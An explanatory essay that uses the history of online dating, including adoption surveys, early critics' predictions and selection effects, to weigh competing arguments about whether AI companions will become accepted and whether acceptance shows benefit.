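# Online dating as a precedent for AI companions: early fears, measured outcomes and what carries over

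## Online dating, AI companions and what people feared

Online dating means using a website or app to find a human romantic partner. It began in the mid-1990s, when many people thought it risky or a little shameful, and meeting online is now the most common way for American couples to get together. An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not its makers designed it for that. AI companions are much newer and attract much of the same distrust, so people compare the two. Some expect companions to become accepted as online dating did, some see its history as a warning, and some think the two have too little in common for either lesson to apply.

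Americans came to accept online dating, but how widely a practice is accepted doesn't show whether it helps or harms the people who use it. The early critics mostly made claims about those effects, and after some thirty years of use researchers can check them.

### From questionnaires to swiping

Before the web, single people used commercial matchmaking such as newspaper classifieds, telephone message services and video dating, according to *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026), an economic study of American dating platforms. *The Overlooked and the Overstudied*, a review of online dating research, dates computer matching to the 1960s and Kiss.com, one of the earliest dating websites, to 1994. Match.com and eHarmony were the big early sites, and Plenty of Fish and OKCupid came later.

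People used these dating sites on a desktop computer and had to write a lot. eHarmony, created by a psychologist and Christian theologian, asked its members 258 questions and used the answers to suggest matches. OKCupid's users answered thousands of questions about themselves and their ideal partner. Match.com charged a monthly fee to contact people, while Plenty of Fish and OKCupid were free and made money from advertising. Many sites promised marriage, or something close to it, and eHarmony advertised its matching method as proven to predict lasting relationships.

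In practice, the sites gave people a long list of possible partners and left them to sort through it. *Online Dating Sheds Its Stigma as Losers.com*, a New York Times article by Harmon (2003), described a 33-year-old teacher in New Jersey who exchanged messages with 120 men in four months. She spoke to 20 by telephone, met 11 and dated four of them several times, but had still not found the right partner. Many other people were dating online by then. Egan's New York Times Magazine cover story, *Love in the Time of No Time*, reported that Americans spent $214.3 million on personals and dating sites in the first half of 2003, almost three times what they spent in all of 2001.

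Dating apps, the second generation, moved online dating to the phone. Grindr, an app for gay men, introduced matching by location in 2009, and Tinder, Hinge and Bumble followed over the next few years. The apps dropped the questionnaire and instead show one profile at a time, mostly photographs, of somebody nearby. The user swipes right if interested and left if not, and typically two people can exchange messages only if both have swiped right. Tinder first sought users among American college students, through fraternities and sororities whose members promoted it on campus. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had ever used online dating rose from 10% in spring 2013 to 27% in 2015. Among the older sites, Match.com, Plenty of Fish and eHarmony all had phone versions by 2010. Match Group now owns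 services from both generations, including Match.com, OKCupid, Tinder and Hinge.

The difference in design between dating sites and apps matters for predicting their effects. Ershov and colleagues model a dating market with three quantities: the number of people in the pool, the effort it takes to look at each one, and how much a profile reveals about whether two people would suit each other. Dating sites enlarged the pool, reduced the effort and provided more information through long profiles. Apps enlarged the pool again and reduced the effort much further, but users probably learn less from a few photographs than from 258 answers. There is no reason to assume that sites and apps had the same effects, and a finding about eHarmony in 2005 may not apply to Tinder in 2020.

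### How many couples meet online

The best American figures come from How Couples Meet and Stay Together (HCMST), a series of nationally representative surveys begun in 2009. Respondents describe in their own words how they met their partner, and the researchers sort each story into every category that fits. A couple who matched on an app and had their first drink in a bar counts in both categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. "Meeting online" is broader than online dating because it includes couples who met through social media, games or chat.

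*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) reports that the share of heterosexual couples who met online rose from zero among those who met before 1995 to about 22% for those who met in 2009 and about 39% for those who met in 2017. Growth took off around 1995 with the first popular web browsers, but the share stayed at roughly 22% from 2005 to 2009, so in 2010 online dating could reasonably have seemed to have peaked. Smartphones restarted the growth, and phone apps account for at least half of the increase from 2010 to 2017. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends, which had been the most common way for heterosexual couples to meet since the end of the Second World War. Same-sex couples, who have a smaller pool of potential partners offline, started meeting online earlier and did so at higher rates. About 65% of those who got together in 2017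 had met online.

Published estimates of the share of new couples who met online differ after 2017. Büyükeren and colleagues, who pooled the HCMST surveys and counted each relationship once, put it at over 40% by 2021. Follett (2026), in *What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?*, gives more than 50% for the same year, citing a chart on the website of Michael Rosenfeld, the Stanford sociologist who leads HCMST. Both figures come from the same interviews, and they most likely differ because few of those interviews concern new couples. According to *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023), HCMST surveyed 3,510 people in 2017, then 2,107 of them again in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. Most already had a partner at the start, so the group who met someone new in 2021 must be small, and the estimate for that year will depend on how the data are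 pooled or smoothed.

The pandemic also made 2021 an unusual year for dating. The share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9% in 2017 to 24.3% in 2022, and *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) attributes most of the rise to the difficulty of starting relationships during the pandemic. When people avoid bars and parties, the online share of new couples can rise even if no more couples than before are meeting online. An online share of between 40% and a little over 50% is about as precise an estimate as anyone can give for 2021.

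Other widely quoted figures measure different things or are not measurements at all. In an interview quoted in Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, Rosenfeld said that 25% to 30% of couples meet on dating apps, a share that has been roughly level since 2017; the rest of the online total met on social media and in other forums. The online share is far lower among all existing couples than among new ones, because many existing couples met before online dating was available. Briefly's *We've always been mesmerized by stories of how couples met* repeats a Pew figure of 10% for all partnered Americans and 20% for those under 30. An animated chart that spread on LinkedIn shows 60% of couples meeting online in 2024, and Relevant's *Turns Out Almost Everyone Will Now Meet Their Spouse Online* repeated that number as fact. HCMST lists no survey after spring 2022, so the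 60% cannot be one of its measurements.

### What an AI companion is

Online dating is meant to lead to a relationship with another person, whereas with an AI companion the relationship is with the software itself. In 2026 that software is normally a large language model, the kind of system behind general-purpose chatbots, that has been given a character. The user types or talks and gets a reply within seconds at any hour. Apps built for the purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, let users choose or write the character. Many companions store details from earlier conversations, so a user who mentioned a job interview on Monday may get a question about it on Thursday. Some also have a voice, pictures or an animated figure. Other people confide in a general assistant instead of a companion app, and that assistant also counts as an AI companion here.

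Estimates of how many people have romantic relationships with chatbots depend heavily on the wording of the question. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in such relationships, collects several surveys. The most informative covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and another 20% to 30% had at least tried one. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, about one in five high school students said that "they or someone they knew" had had a romantic relationship with an AI, but many of them could have been referring to the same classmate. The largest figure, 71% of British and American adults, is for experience with "AI companions or chatbots", which might include people who have only used a chatbot for everyday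 tasks such as finding a recipe.

### Five predictions

Journalists, psychologists and sociologists raised the early objections to online dating over some twenty years, and these objections amount to five predictions. The critics rarely stated them in a testable form, but they can be restated that way.

Deception was among the earliest worries. The psychologist Kimberly Young, who studied what she called internet addiction, warned in 1998 of lies "easily concealed from the safety of the computer", and in 2007 Robert Epstein described online dating in Scientific American as "deception at light speed". Later press reports added sexual harassment and disease. Some people do lie in their profiles or do worse when they meet, but the prediction to test is that people who meet online are deceived or harmed more often than people who meet in bars, at work or through friends. Rosenfeld and colleagues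 doubt that lying is more common online, since people misrepresented themselves to dates long before the internet. They also credit the apps with letting users block unpleasant strangers before meeting them in person. Blocking offers much less protection against the more serious dangers, which begin at the first meeting.

The worry about commitment had more theory behind it. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, argued in *Alone Together* (2011) and *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) that life online was weakening people's ties to each other. In *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, Rosenfeld (2017) retells her case of a man called Danny, who left his girlfriend because he suspected he could find someone more attractive by searching online. He went on a few dates, found nobody better, began to distrust his own judgement and eventually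 called the endless choice "toxic". The journalist Dan Slater had collected similar stories in *Love in the Time of Algorithms* (2013), from people whose time on dating sites had made every relationship seem disposable.

Both books draw on choice-overload theory, which the psychologist Barry Schwartz popularised as the "paradox of choice". The theory holds that people with more options choose worse and feel worse about what they chose. The effect is strongest for "maximisers", who want the best option and will not settle for one that is good enough. A maximiser can compare six options, but cannot compare thousands, and so either chooses in frustration or keeps wondering about the ones left unseen.

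The best-known evidence for the theory is a study of jam sales by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set out samples in a supermarket, sometimes of six jams and sometimes of 24, and gave shoppers a discount coupon. Shoppers tasted about the same number either way, 1.4 on average from the small display and 1.5 from the large one. But 30% of those who saw six jams bought a jar with the coupon, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. The effect appears enormous, and several writers applied it directly to dating.

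Rosenfeld gives three reasons for not doing so. People can easily walk away from jam, but the wish for love and company is much harder to put off. The experimenters also left out strawberry and raspberry, the most popular flavours, and so removed the main benefit of a large selection, which is that it probably includes what you want. Finally, the result did not generalise even to other shopping: when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled the published experiments in 2010, they found no overall effect of choice overload. An average near zero is compatible with overload in some settings, possibly including dating, but it means choice overload is not a general law that critics can apply to dating without studying couples.

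According to a rival theory, which Rosenfeld calls the advantages of choice, a bigger pool should help people with unusual requirements, or few eligible people nearby, find a better match. This theory predicts that couples who met online will break up less and marry sooner, whereas choice overload predicts that they will break up more and marry less. The pessimistic case doesn't depend on choice overload, though. In the model that Ershov and colleagues use, people who can look at another profile with almost no effort keep looking, so any given user's chance of pairing off falls even though nobody is confused or unhappy.

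Casual sex became the leading fear only when dating apps arrived. In August 2015, Vanity Fair published "Tinder and the Dawn of the 'Dating Apocalypse'" by Nancy Jo Sales. One man in the article, who worked in finance, hoped to sleep with 100 women in a year and had slept with five in the past eight days (Speed, 2015, *Technology isn't ruining modern dating*). Sales called dating apps "the free-market economy come to sex" (quoted in the trade publication Global Dating Insights, 2015). Tinder attacked the article in a long series of Twitter posts and maintained that most of its users wanted "meaningful connections".

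Sales had interviewed more than 50 women aged 19 to 29 in New York, Indiana and Delaware, according to the Irish Examiner's *Has Tinder really ushered in a dating apocalypse?*. Those interviews may well describe a real scene, but they cannot show how common it was or whether the same men had behaved any differently in 2010. Speed replied that apps do not change what people want and only make it easier to get. The article treated two testable predictions as one: that apps increase casual sex, and that lasting relationships and marriages decline as a result. Apps could increase casual sex without causing that decline.

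Other critics feared that the internet as a whole, including online dating, would weaken ties with friends and family because time at a screen replaces time with other people. Turkle also argued that people lose the ability to listen face to face. Early evidence seemed to support them. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers to 93 Pittsburgh families who were getting internet access for the first time, and recorded how long they spent online. Over the next one to two years, heavier use was associated with slightly less family conversation, more loneliness and more depression. When the researchers followed the same families for another year, most of the bad effects disappeared. By 2017, other scholars had cited the paper reporting harm more than 4,600 times and the follow-up about 1,900 times. The first paper came out four years earlier, but even in 2015 and 2016 it drew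 almost twice as many citations. If the critics are right about dating, people who look for partners online should see less of their friends and relatives. This is separate from whether friends still introduce couples to each other, which they clearly do less often than before.

Lastly, people assumed that only the desperate would sign up. "Do only losers look for love on the Internet?" a 24-year-old teaching assistant in Texas asked in a 2003 report by VOA, the American state broadcaster. Trish McDermott of Match.com told the same reporter that some of the site's first married couples lied to friends and relatives about how they had met. This stigma later faded, according to polls, but it may have had some basis at first. Fiore's MIT thesis on online personals cites a 1990 comparison in which clients of a British dating service were similar to other people in income and class but had weaker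 dating skills. When a service has few users, and most of them have struggled to meet anyone elsewhere, they will differ from the general population. That difference should shrink as the service spreads, and by August 2003 American personals sites were already drawing 40 million visitors a month, equal to half the country's single adults.

### Why comparisons of couples mislead

The main difficulty in testing the other fears is that people who date online may be different to start with, as the jibe about losers implied. If they are, their relationships will turn out differently whatever the website does. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from who joined each group rather than what happened to them there.

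An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose that where couples meet has no effect on them, and that 60% of couples who want to marry soon do so within three years, compared with 20% of couples in no hurry. Suppose also that 80 of 100 couples from a dating site want to marry soon, because its long questionnaire deters less serious people, compared with 30 of 100 couples who met in bars. Within three years, 52 of the dating site couples would marry (48 who wanted to marry soon and 4 who were in no hurry), compared with 32 of the bar couples (18 and 14). A newspaper could truthfully report that couples who meet online are far more likely to marry, even though the site had no effect on whether they did.

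Selection can hide harm just as easily. If the site lowered every couple's chance of marrying by ten percentage points, its 100 couples would still produce 42 marriages to the bar's 32, and the headline would be the same.

Some of the early alarm rested on a cruder version of this mistake. In an informal survey in 2002, divorce lawyers said that 68% of divorce cases involved a spouse who had met someone new over the internet. But divorce lawyers see only marriages that failed, and without data on couples who used the internet and stayed together, nobody can tell whether going online raised the risk of divorce. Young's warnings about online lovers had the same weakness, because she had recruited people who said the internet was already disrupting their lives.

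Researchers can't randomly assign people to meet partners online or offline, so they have to deal with selection in other ways. One way is to follow couples over several years and compare those of similar age, education and background, as Rosenfeld does with HCMST. This accounts only for measured differences, and eagerness to marry is hard to measure. Rosenfeld states that he is not claiming a causal effect. Another way is to find something that pushed people towards online dating but had little to do with what they wanted. Büyükeren and colleagues use Tinder's decision to launch through fraternities and sororities. Studies of the second kind deserve more weight on questions of cause, though each depends on its own assumptions.

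The same problem is more serious for AI companions. If a survey finds that their users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

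## Three views of what the precedent shows

AI companions are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects, so people who want to predict them often reason from how an earlier, similar technology turned out. Those who cite online dating disagree about what it shows. Few set out a whole argument, and most mention online dating only in passing, so readers have to reconstruct some of the reasoning behind each position.

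### People will accept AI companions too

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, has made the comparison several times. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, quotes her comparing chatbot romance with online dating some twenty years earlier, when couples were embarrassed to admit how they had met. "Now everyone does it," she said. In a later podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, she said that attitudes to AI friends had already begun to change. She said people would never have admitted to having one when Replika started in 2017, and now they hear about them all the time.

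Kuyda also thinks companions meet a real need because of how people used her first one. She built it from the text messages of a close friend who had died, and strangers who tried it talked to it far more openly than she expected. She argues, roughly, that people's embarrassment about looking for love through a computer faded once enough of them did it, and that the wish for someone who listens is common enough for the same to happen with companions.

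The communication researchers Dehnert and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *The robots are here and the pleasure seekers are going to fall*, make the more cautious prediction that relationships with machines will become more common. They recall that many couples who met online used to invent stories about how they met, and infer that norms "may well evolve" to include love and friendship with machines. They also dispute that only lonely people want such partners, though the early research they mention is largely about sex robots. They leave open whether these relationships are good for people, acknowledging "surprisingly little research that examines the effects of machine partners".

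Kuyda, Dehnert and Van Ouytsel exaggerate how common online dating has become. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel call anyone who didn't meet their partner on Tinder, Grindr or Hinge an outlier, but most couples still meet in other ways. The exaggeration barely weakens the argument, which requires only that most people stopped disapproving of online dating.

Even if people will accept companions, the alarm is misplaced only if what people choose for themselves is usually good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended a similar view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though he did not mention online dating. He said that when someone values a thing that an outsider thinks is bad, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong". He expected society to find the vocabulary to explain why AI friends are valuable, and the stigma to disappear.

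The full argument, which therefore has to be pieced together from what several people have said, is that the fears about online dating were mostly wrong and people dropped them as they gained experience. AI companions attract the same sort of distrust, so people will drop that too, and will be right to. Kuyda, Zuckerberg and the two researchers don't try to show that the old fears were wrong. Kuyda also shares some of the new fears. She calls it "really dangerous" for companies to keep users chatting as long as possible, and wants to keep companions away from children until somebody knows how children are affected.

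### Society should not wait so long again

Other people look at the same history and worry about the order of events. Nobody seems to have made the whole of this argument from online dating, but a reconstruction would go like this:

1. Online dating became normal before anyone had good evidence of its effects.
2. Some of its costs appeared only later, when apps took over from dating sites.
3. By that time the technology was hard to change.
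4. AI companions are also spreading ahead of the evidence.
5. So society should set limits on companions now, without waiting for the evidence to be complete.

The evidence came late, at least for apps. Many young Americans were using dating apps by 2015, but the study based on Tinder's campus launch appeared only in 2026.

Brian Willoughby, who studies young adults' relationships at Brigham Young University, is a fairly sympathetic critic of dating apps. In *Why Dating is in Decline & How to Fix It*, a 2026 Stronger Marriage Connection podcast episode, he credits apps with giving single people access to many more possible partners. But somebody who swipes a hundred times and gets three matches has also been rejected 97 times, and Willoughby thinks this produces a "rejection mindset" that makes people more anxious about dating. The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft is harsher. In *Couples Around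 the World Who Met In Real Life Are Happier*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage, she concludes from an international survey that online dating illustrates "how the promise of new technology can ring hollow". A dating service that produces couples no better than those who met in bars has disappointed its customers, but it hasn't necessarily harmed them. Hopcroft doesn't discuss AI companions.

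In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don't Have to Accept Them*, Grant Bailey and Michael Toscano argue that Americans can choose together whether to accept AI partners. In their 2025 survey, 74% of young adults were uncomfortable with AI romance or thought it unethical, and only 7% were open to an AI partner. Bailey and Toscano think this majority can "just say no" if it is vocal enough, and they point to recent wins against technology companies, such as the Supreme Court decision that let states require age checks on pornography sites. They don't argue from online dating, and its history complicates their case, because people disapproved of that too and then stopped. Among young adults without a partner in their survey, 80% of those earning $100,000 or more opposed AI partners or felt uneasy about them, compared with 64% of those earning under $40,000, a gap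 that hints at how opinion might shift.

The writer Freya India comes closest to making the complete argument, but her precedent is online pornography. According to the Wheatley Institute's *Don't Let AI Teach Young People About Romance*, she sees the response to AI companions as a repeat of the early response to pornography, when people ignored or mocked the concerns and some celebrated the practice. An essay in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald treats dating apps as an earlier stage of the same change. It argues that apps and social media had already made intimacy something to curate and optimise, and that AI companionship "extends that logic to its endpoint". If that is right, any damage done by apps is direct evidence about companions. But "logic" is vague, and someone can write a careful dating profile and still want an ordinary marriage.

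Acting early also has drawbacks. If lawmakers had heeded the warnings of 1998 and restricted dating sites until researchers could show they were safe, the people who lost most would have been those with few potential partners nearby, including many gay men and lesbians. The argument for regulating AI companions sooner depends on whether online dating caused serious harms that early rules would have prevented.

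### A chatbot is not a matchmaker

Both of these readings assume that online dating and AI companions are similar enough to compare. Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, distinguished between the two in 2025. He contrasted tools that help people do something or get better at it with software that is "trying to create an emotional connection with you", the technology writer Jamie Ashcroft reported. Hinge's *Sessions Live Recap* (2025) quotes McLeod describing Hinge as "a dating app that's meant to get you out on dates". The market research firm Sensor Tower, quoted by DatingNews, similarly contrasts dating apps, which people leave after a successful match, with AI companions, which offer an ongoing relationship inside the app.

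Most of what researchers have learned about online dating is about human couples. If couples who met on Match.com stay together as long as other couples, that reflects well on Match.com, but researchers can't infer anything from that about a man whose girlfriend is a Replika character. His relationship has no second person whose happiness they could measure, and no marriage that could succeed or fail.

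The difference may matter because, Willoughby argues, lasting marriages depend on two people giving things up for each other, and an AI companion never needs its user to give up anything. He calls it "the sugar high of a relationship", pleasant for a while but no help in building a real one. Salon quotes a related worry from Dorothy Leidner, who teaches business ethics at the University of Virginia, that people with AI partners will not learn "how to deal with conflict and get along with people different from us". People who meet through Tinder get some practice at this, even when the date goes badly.

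McLeod, Willoughby and Leidner were not responding to Kuyda, so the conclusion that her comparison fails is an inference from their remarks, though a small one. McLeod's motives deserve some suspicion, because people content with a chatbot have less reason to pay for Hinge. But Kuyda has the opposite interest. According to Hadero (2024), she described her company's goal as "de-stigmatizing romantic relationships with AI".

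The distinction between a matchmaker and a partner undermines predictions from online dating about what companions do to people. It doesn't necessarily undermine predictions about whether society will accept companions, because people might get used to both technologies in much the same way. The distinction also doesn't show that companions are bad, as McLeod thinks they are. In *Mark Zuckerberg's dream for AI chatbots to become your friend* (Lake, 2025), he compares them to junk food and predicts that they will "displace the human relationships that people should be cultivating". He would need evidence about companions themselves to support that claim.

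The main reply is that an AI companion may also lead to other people. Kuyda calls AI romance "a great stepping stone for actual romantic relationships", and Zuckerberg guesses that AI friends will probably not replace contact in person. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes companions as training wheels for social life. Its best example is a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a chatbot called Noora and became better at responding with empathy, including to real people. The result is encouraging, but Noora's designers meant it for rehearsal and not as a replacement for people, which puts it on the same side of McLeod's line as a dating app. The study shows that a chatbot can teach social skills, but not that one presenting itself as a girlfriend will do so.

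### What one precedent can show

An argument from precedent works only if the features the two technologies share caused the earlier outcome. Online dating and AI companions are both private, and both embarrassed early users when they were new. But people may have accepted online dating because it produced ordinary couples, which is unrelated to those shared features. Someone who disapproved of dating sites could still meet a friend's boyfriend and like him.

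Friends have much less to get used to when the partner is an AI companion. Dawson (2024), in *Meet the people bringing their virtual relationships into the IRL*, interviewed a woman who told her best friend about Zack, the companion she had created on Replika. The friend was kind about it and exchanged hellos with him. For a while she asked how things were going, but then she seemed to forget that Zack existed. Two more friends lost interest in the same way. These few anecdotes can't establish how acceptance works, but they suggest that friends tolerate an AI companion rather than welcome it as a family would welcome a son-in-law whom their daughter met on Tinder.

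Another weakness is that everyone picks the comparison after seeing how the earlier case ended. Kuyda chose online dating in 2023, when she knew that people had come to accept it. India chose pornography and McLeod chose junk food. When the podcast host asked whether companions might replace human friends, Kuyda compared companions to nuclear power because it can be either dangerous or useful. Each comparison fits what the speaker already believed. A fairer method would be to decide first which features of AI companions matter, then look for earlier technologies that had them, including any that turned out badly.

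People also tend to remember the technologies that succeeded. Video dating and telephone personals were embarrassing too, but neither became a common way to meet, and nobody now cites them to show that stigma fades. 404 Media made a similar point about Zuckerberg's prediction about AI friends, noting that Meta had spent billions of dollars on the metaverse, its plan for social life in virtual reality, which the outlet called a failure. If ten such technologies met with disapproval and only three overcame it, someone who remembers just those three will wrongly conclude that disapproval always fades.

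The most serious mistake is to treat acceptance as proof of benefit. Cigarettes were socially accepted for decades while they killed people, and many people have been ashamed of hearing aids that helped them. Acceptance is especially weak evidence when companies are working to produce it. In February 2026 the companion company EVA AI took over a Manhattan wine bar for people to go on dates with its chatbots, and Salon reports that the company wanted to make such relationships the "new normal". Salon also finds the industry's talk of stigma disingenuous, because so many people already use companions and talk about them. That conclusion seems hasty, since many people can still hide a common practice, as some of Match.com's first married couples hid that they had used the site.

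Zuckerberg tries to connect acceptance with benefit by assuming that users know best. This has some merit, since people know things about their own lives that critics don't. Patel replied that people who use TikTok might not say they were happy with how much time they spend on it. Users' judgement also leaves out the effects on other people. If many young men gave up dating because they preferred chatbots, the women who might have met them would be affected too, and a survey of satisfied users would not measure that.

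### Technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, places this history among similar fears that go back well before the internet. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to alcoholism, though many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

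Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People begin to worry about a new technology, often because they connect it with an existing problem such as teenage violence. Politicians take up the worry, which is popular and carries little risk for them, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory from their work on the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms everyone. Later they ask better questions about which uses affect which people, but before they get far, a newer technology arrives and the public starts to worry about that instead.

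Orben's account gives some support to the expectation that alarm over AI companions will fade, but it also removes the usual reason for thinking that a faded alarm was false. In the cases she describes, evidence did not settle the public's concerns; instead, "society simply moves on". If that happened with online dating, the calm that followed doesn't show whether the critics were right, and the only way to find out is to look at what happened to the people who used it.

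Her paper also supports the case for acting early. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, it is so embedded in daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben therefore recommends acting on incomplete evidence, watching the results and changing course when necessary. She rejects the stricter rule that companies must first prove a product harmless, because it leaves out the benefits. She was more impatient by 2025, when the University of Cambridge reported that she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell had described research on digital harms as stuck in a "failing cycle", too slow to let governments hold technology companies to account.

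Orben thinks the past is often too different from the future to predict it, but she also complains that researchers treat each invention as if nothing like it had existed before. One remedy she favours is to compare technologies by the activities they make possible. By that test, online dating resembles AI companions in letting people talk intimately with someone they have never met, but only online dating can lead to a meeting in person.

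Orben wrote about children and mass media, not dating or chatbots. Most of her cases are technologies that people kept using, so her history may have the same survivorship bias. She expects that somebody will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful, and she wants researchers to be able to recognise it in time.

### The points in dispute

The people on the different sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kuyda and McLeod both object to products that companies design to hold users' attention, and both say they would rather measure whether people's lives improve. Most of what still divides the three views comes down to six questions of fact:

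- How did people come to accept online dating? If they did so because they saw that it worked, their acceptance is some evidence of benefit. If they merely got used to it, or responded to advertising, it isn't.
- Did online dating change how many people marry and divorce? The fears of the 2010s were largely about this, and the claim that they were mistaken depends heavily on the answer.
- Are couples who met online less happy or less likely to last? Online dating could leave the number of marriages unchanged and still make them worse.
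- Did people who looked for partners online see less of their friends and family, or become lonelier? Of all the old fears, this is the one that applies most directly to AI companions, because it doesn't depend on what kind of partner the user ends up with.
- Who dealt with fraud and assault, and how quickly? An article in The Conversation, whose author thinks online dating is good for people overall, says that the industry was slow to respond to long-standing problems. If companies acted only under pressure, there is less reason to rely on the makers of companions to act by themselves.
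- Do AI companions take the place of human relationships, or do they help people to form them? The history of online dating cannot answer this, and anyone who wants to know will have to study the people who use companions.

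## How online dating became acceptable, and whether AI companions are following

Most of the measured change in Americans' opinion of online dating came between 2005 and 2013, before many people had used a dating app. The figures come from Pew Research Center (2016), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which read people the same statements in September 2005, May 2013 and the summer of 2015 and asked whether they agreed. These are the shares of internet users who did:

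| Statement | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Online dating is a good way to meet people" | 44% | 59% | 62% |
| "People who use online dating sites are desperate" | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| Online dating helps people find a better match, because they get to know more people | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Online dating is easier and more efficient than other ways of meeting people | 33% | – | 48% |
| Online dating keeps people from settling down, because they always have other options | – | 32% | 30% |
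| Online dating is more dangerous than other ways of meeting people | – | – | 56% |

The well-known decline in the "desperate" figures took place among internet users, though people often quote the figures as if they described all Americans. Nearly all of the decline had happened by May 2013, and the two-point drop after that is small enough to be chance. Among all adults, including those who were not online, Pew reports that 23% called online daters desperate in both 2013 and 2015.

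Fears about what online dating does to people hardly changed. In both 2013 and 2015, about a third of adults thought it kept people from settling down, and in 2015, 58% considered it more dangerous than other ways of meeting. Pew Research Center (2016) found that people who had dated online were much more likely than those who had not to call it a good way to meet people (80% against 55%), but almost equally likely to think it kept people from settling down (31% against 32%). Of the online daters, 16% agreed that people who use dating sites are desperate.

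By 2015 most Americans had accepted online dating, but many of them still believed what the critics had said about it. This makes it harder to argue that Americans tried online dating, found the fears were false and dropped them.

Later polls suggest that people have cooled towards the apps. The Star's *Looking for love online?* (2023) reports that 48% of the 6,034 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in July 2022 called dating sites a safe way to meet people, while 49% said they were not safe. This doesn't show a trend, because asking whether dating sites are safe differs from asking whether they are more dangerous than other ways of meeting people. Fortune (2025) quotes Spencer Rascoff, the chief executive of Match Group, admitting that looking at a photo and judging it is "cringy for a lot of Gen Z people", meaning those born since about 1997. Match (2025) reported that 47% of single Americans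 in its yearly survey felt burned out by dating, but the survey's own website, Singles in America's *The Great Relationship Reset*, gives 53% without explaining the difference. Both figures are about dating in general, not apps.

Most of this is dissatisfaction with the apps, though, and nothing in these later polls suggests that people are once again embarrassed to have used them.

### Why opinion changed

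Online dating probably needed more than time to become acceptable. English newspapers carried advertisements for husbands and wives from the 1690s, and placing a personal ad was still slightly embarrassing three centuries later. In 1965 students at Harvard started Operation Match, which charged students three dollars to fill in a questionnaire and be paired by computer. It met some of the same doubts as online dating about whether a normal person should need a machine to find a date. Neither personal ads nor Operation Match became a common way for Americans to meet partners.

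One likely cause is that the early services had users who badly needed them. People with few potential partners nearby, such as gay men and lesbians, had the most to gain from a bigger pool, so they had more reason to put up with the stigma. The early lead of same-sex couples in the HCMST surveys supports this as an account of who adopted online dating first. It fits middle-aged people less well. Most people their age are married, so they should also have had reason to start early, but according to Pew Research Center (2016), use by people in their late fifties and early sixties jumped only between 2013 and 2015, at the same time as use by people under 25.

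It is much less clear that these early users changed anyone else's mind. Gay couples faced a lot of disapproval in 2005, so they were in no position to make dating sites respectable. They probably helped indirectly, by keeping the services in business until many other people had joined, some of whom then married and told their friends how they had met.

The best-supported explanation for the growing acceptance of online dating is that more people came to know couples who had met online. The share of people who personally knew someone in a marriage or long-term relationship that began online rose from 15% in 2005 to 29% in 2013, then stayed at 29% in 2015. Approval also rose sharply between 2005 and 2013 and then levelled off, which fits this explanation well.

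Knowing a couple who met online probably helped people accept online dating, but it can't explain the whole rise in approval. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of people who knew such a couple rose by 14 percentage points, while approval rose by 15. Even if all of those additional people had switched from disapproving to approving, that would not quite account for the change. The effect may also have been much smaller. In 2015, online daters were 25 points more likely than other people to call online dating a good way to meet. If knowing a couple makes as much difference as having dated online, the 14-point increase would have raised approval by only three or four points. People who know online daters also differ from people who don't. In 2015, 58% of college graduates knew somebody who had dated online, compared with 25% of people who had not studied beyond high school, and graduates may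 have approved for other reasons.

Smartphones don't explain the change in opinion well. In May 2013, when most of the measured change had already happened, only 7% of smartphone owners had ever used a dating app. Over the next two years, use of online dating among Americans aged 18 to 24 nearly tripled, but opinion barely changed. Phones greatly increased the number of couples who met online, but only after most internet users had stopped objecting.

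Online dating may also have become more acceptable because people got used to the internet itself. Someone who already banks, shops and talks to friends online has less reason to think it odd to look for a partner there. Pew's 2015 figures for all adults and for internet users suggest that about half of the 13% of adults who were offline called online daters desperate, compared with 19% of internet users. That gap of roughly 30 points is far larger than the eight-point gap between people who had dated online and people who hadn't. However, the estimate rests on about 260 offline adults, and people who were offline in 2015 were mostly older, so age may account for part of the gap.

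If that was the main cause, Americans' acceptance of online dating is weak evidence that it worked well, and people might come to accept AI companions simply because chatbots become ordinary.

### How many people have a romantic AI companion

Chatbots are quickly becoming ordinary. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, although the question wording changed slightly. Among people who don't use them, only 14% gave fear of being judged as a major or minor reason, which suggests that everyday uses such as planning a holiday carry little stigma.

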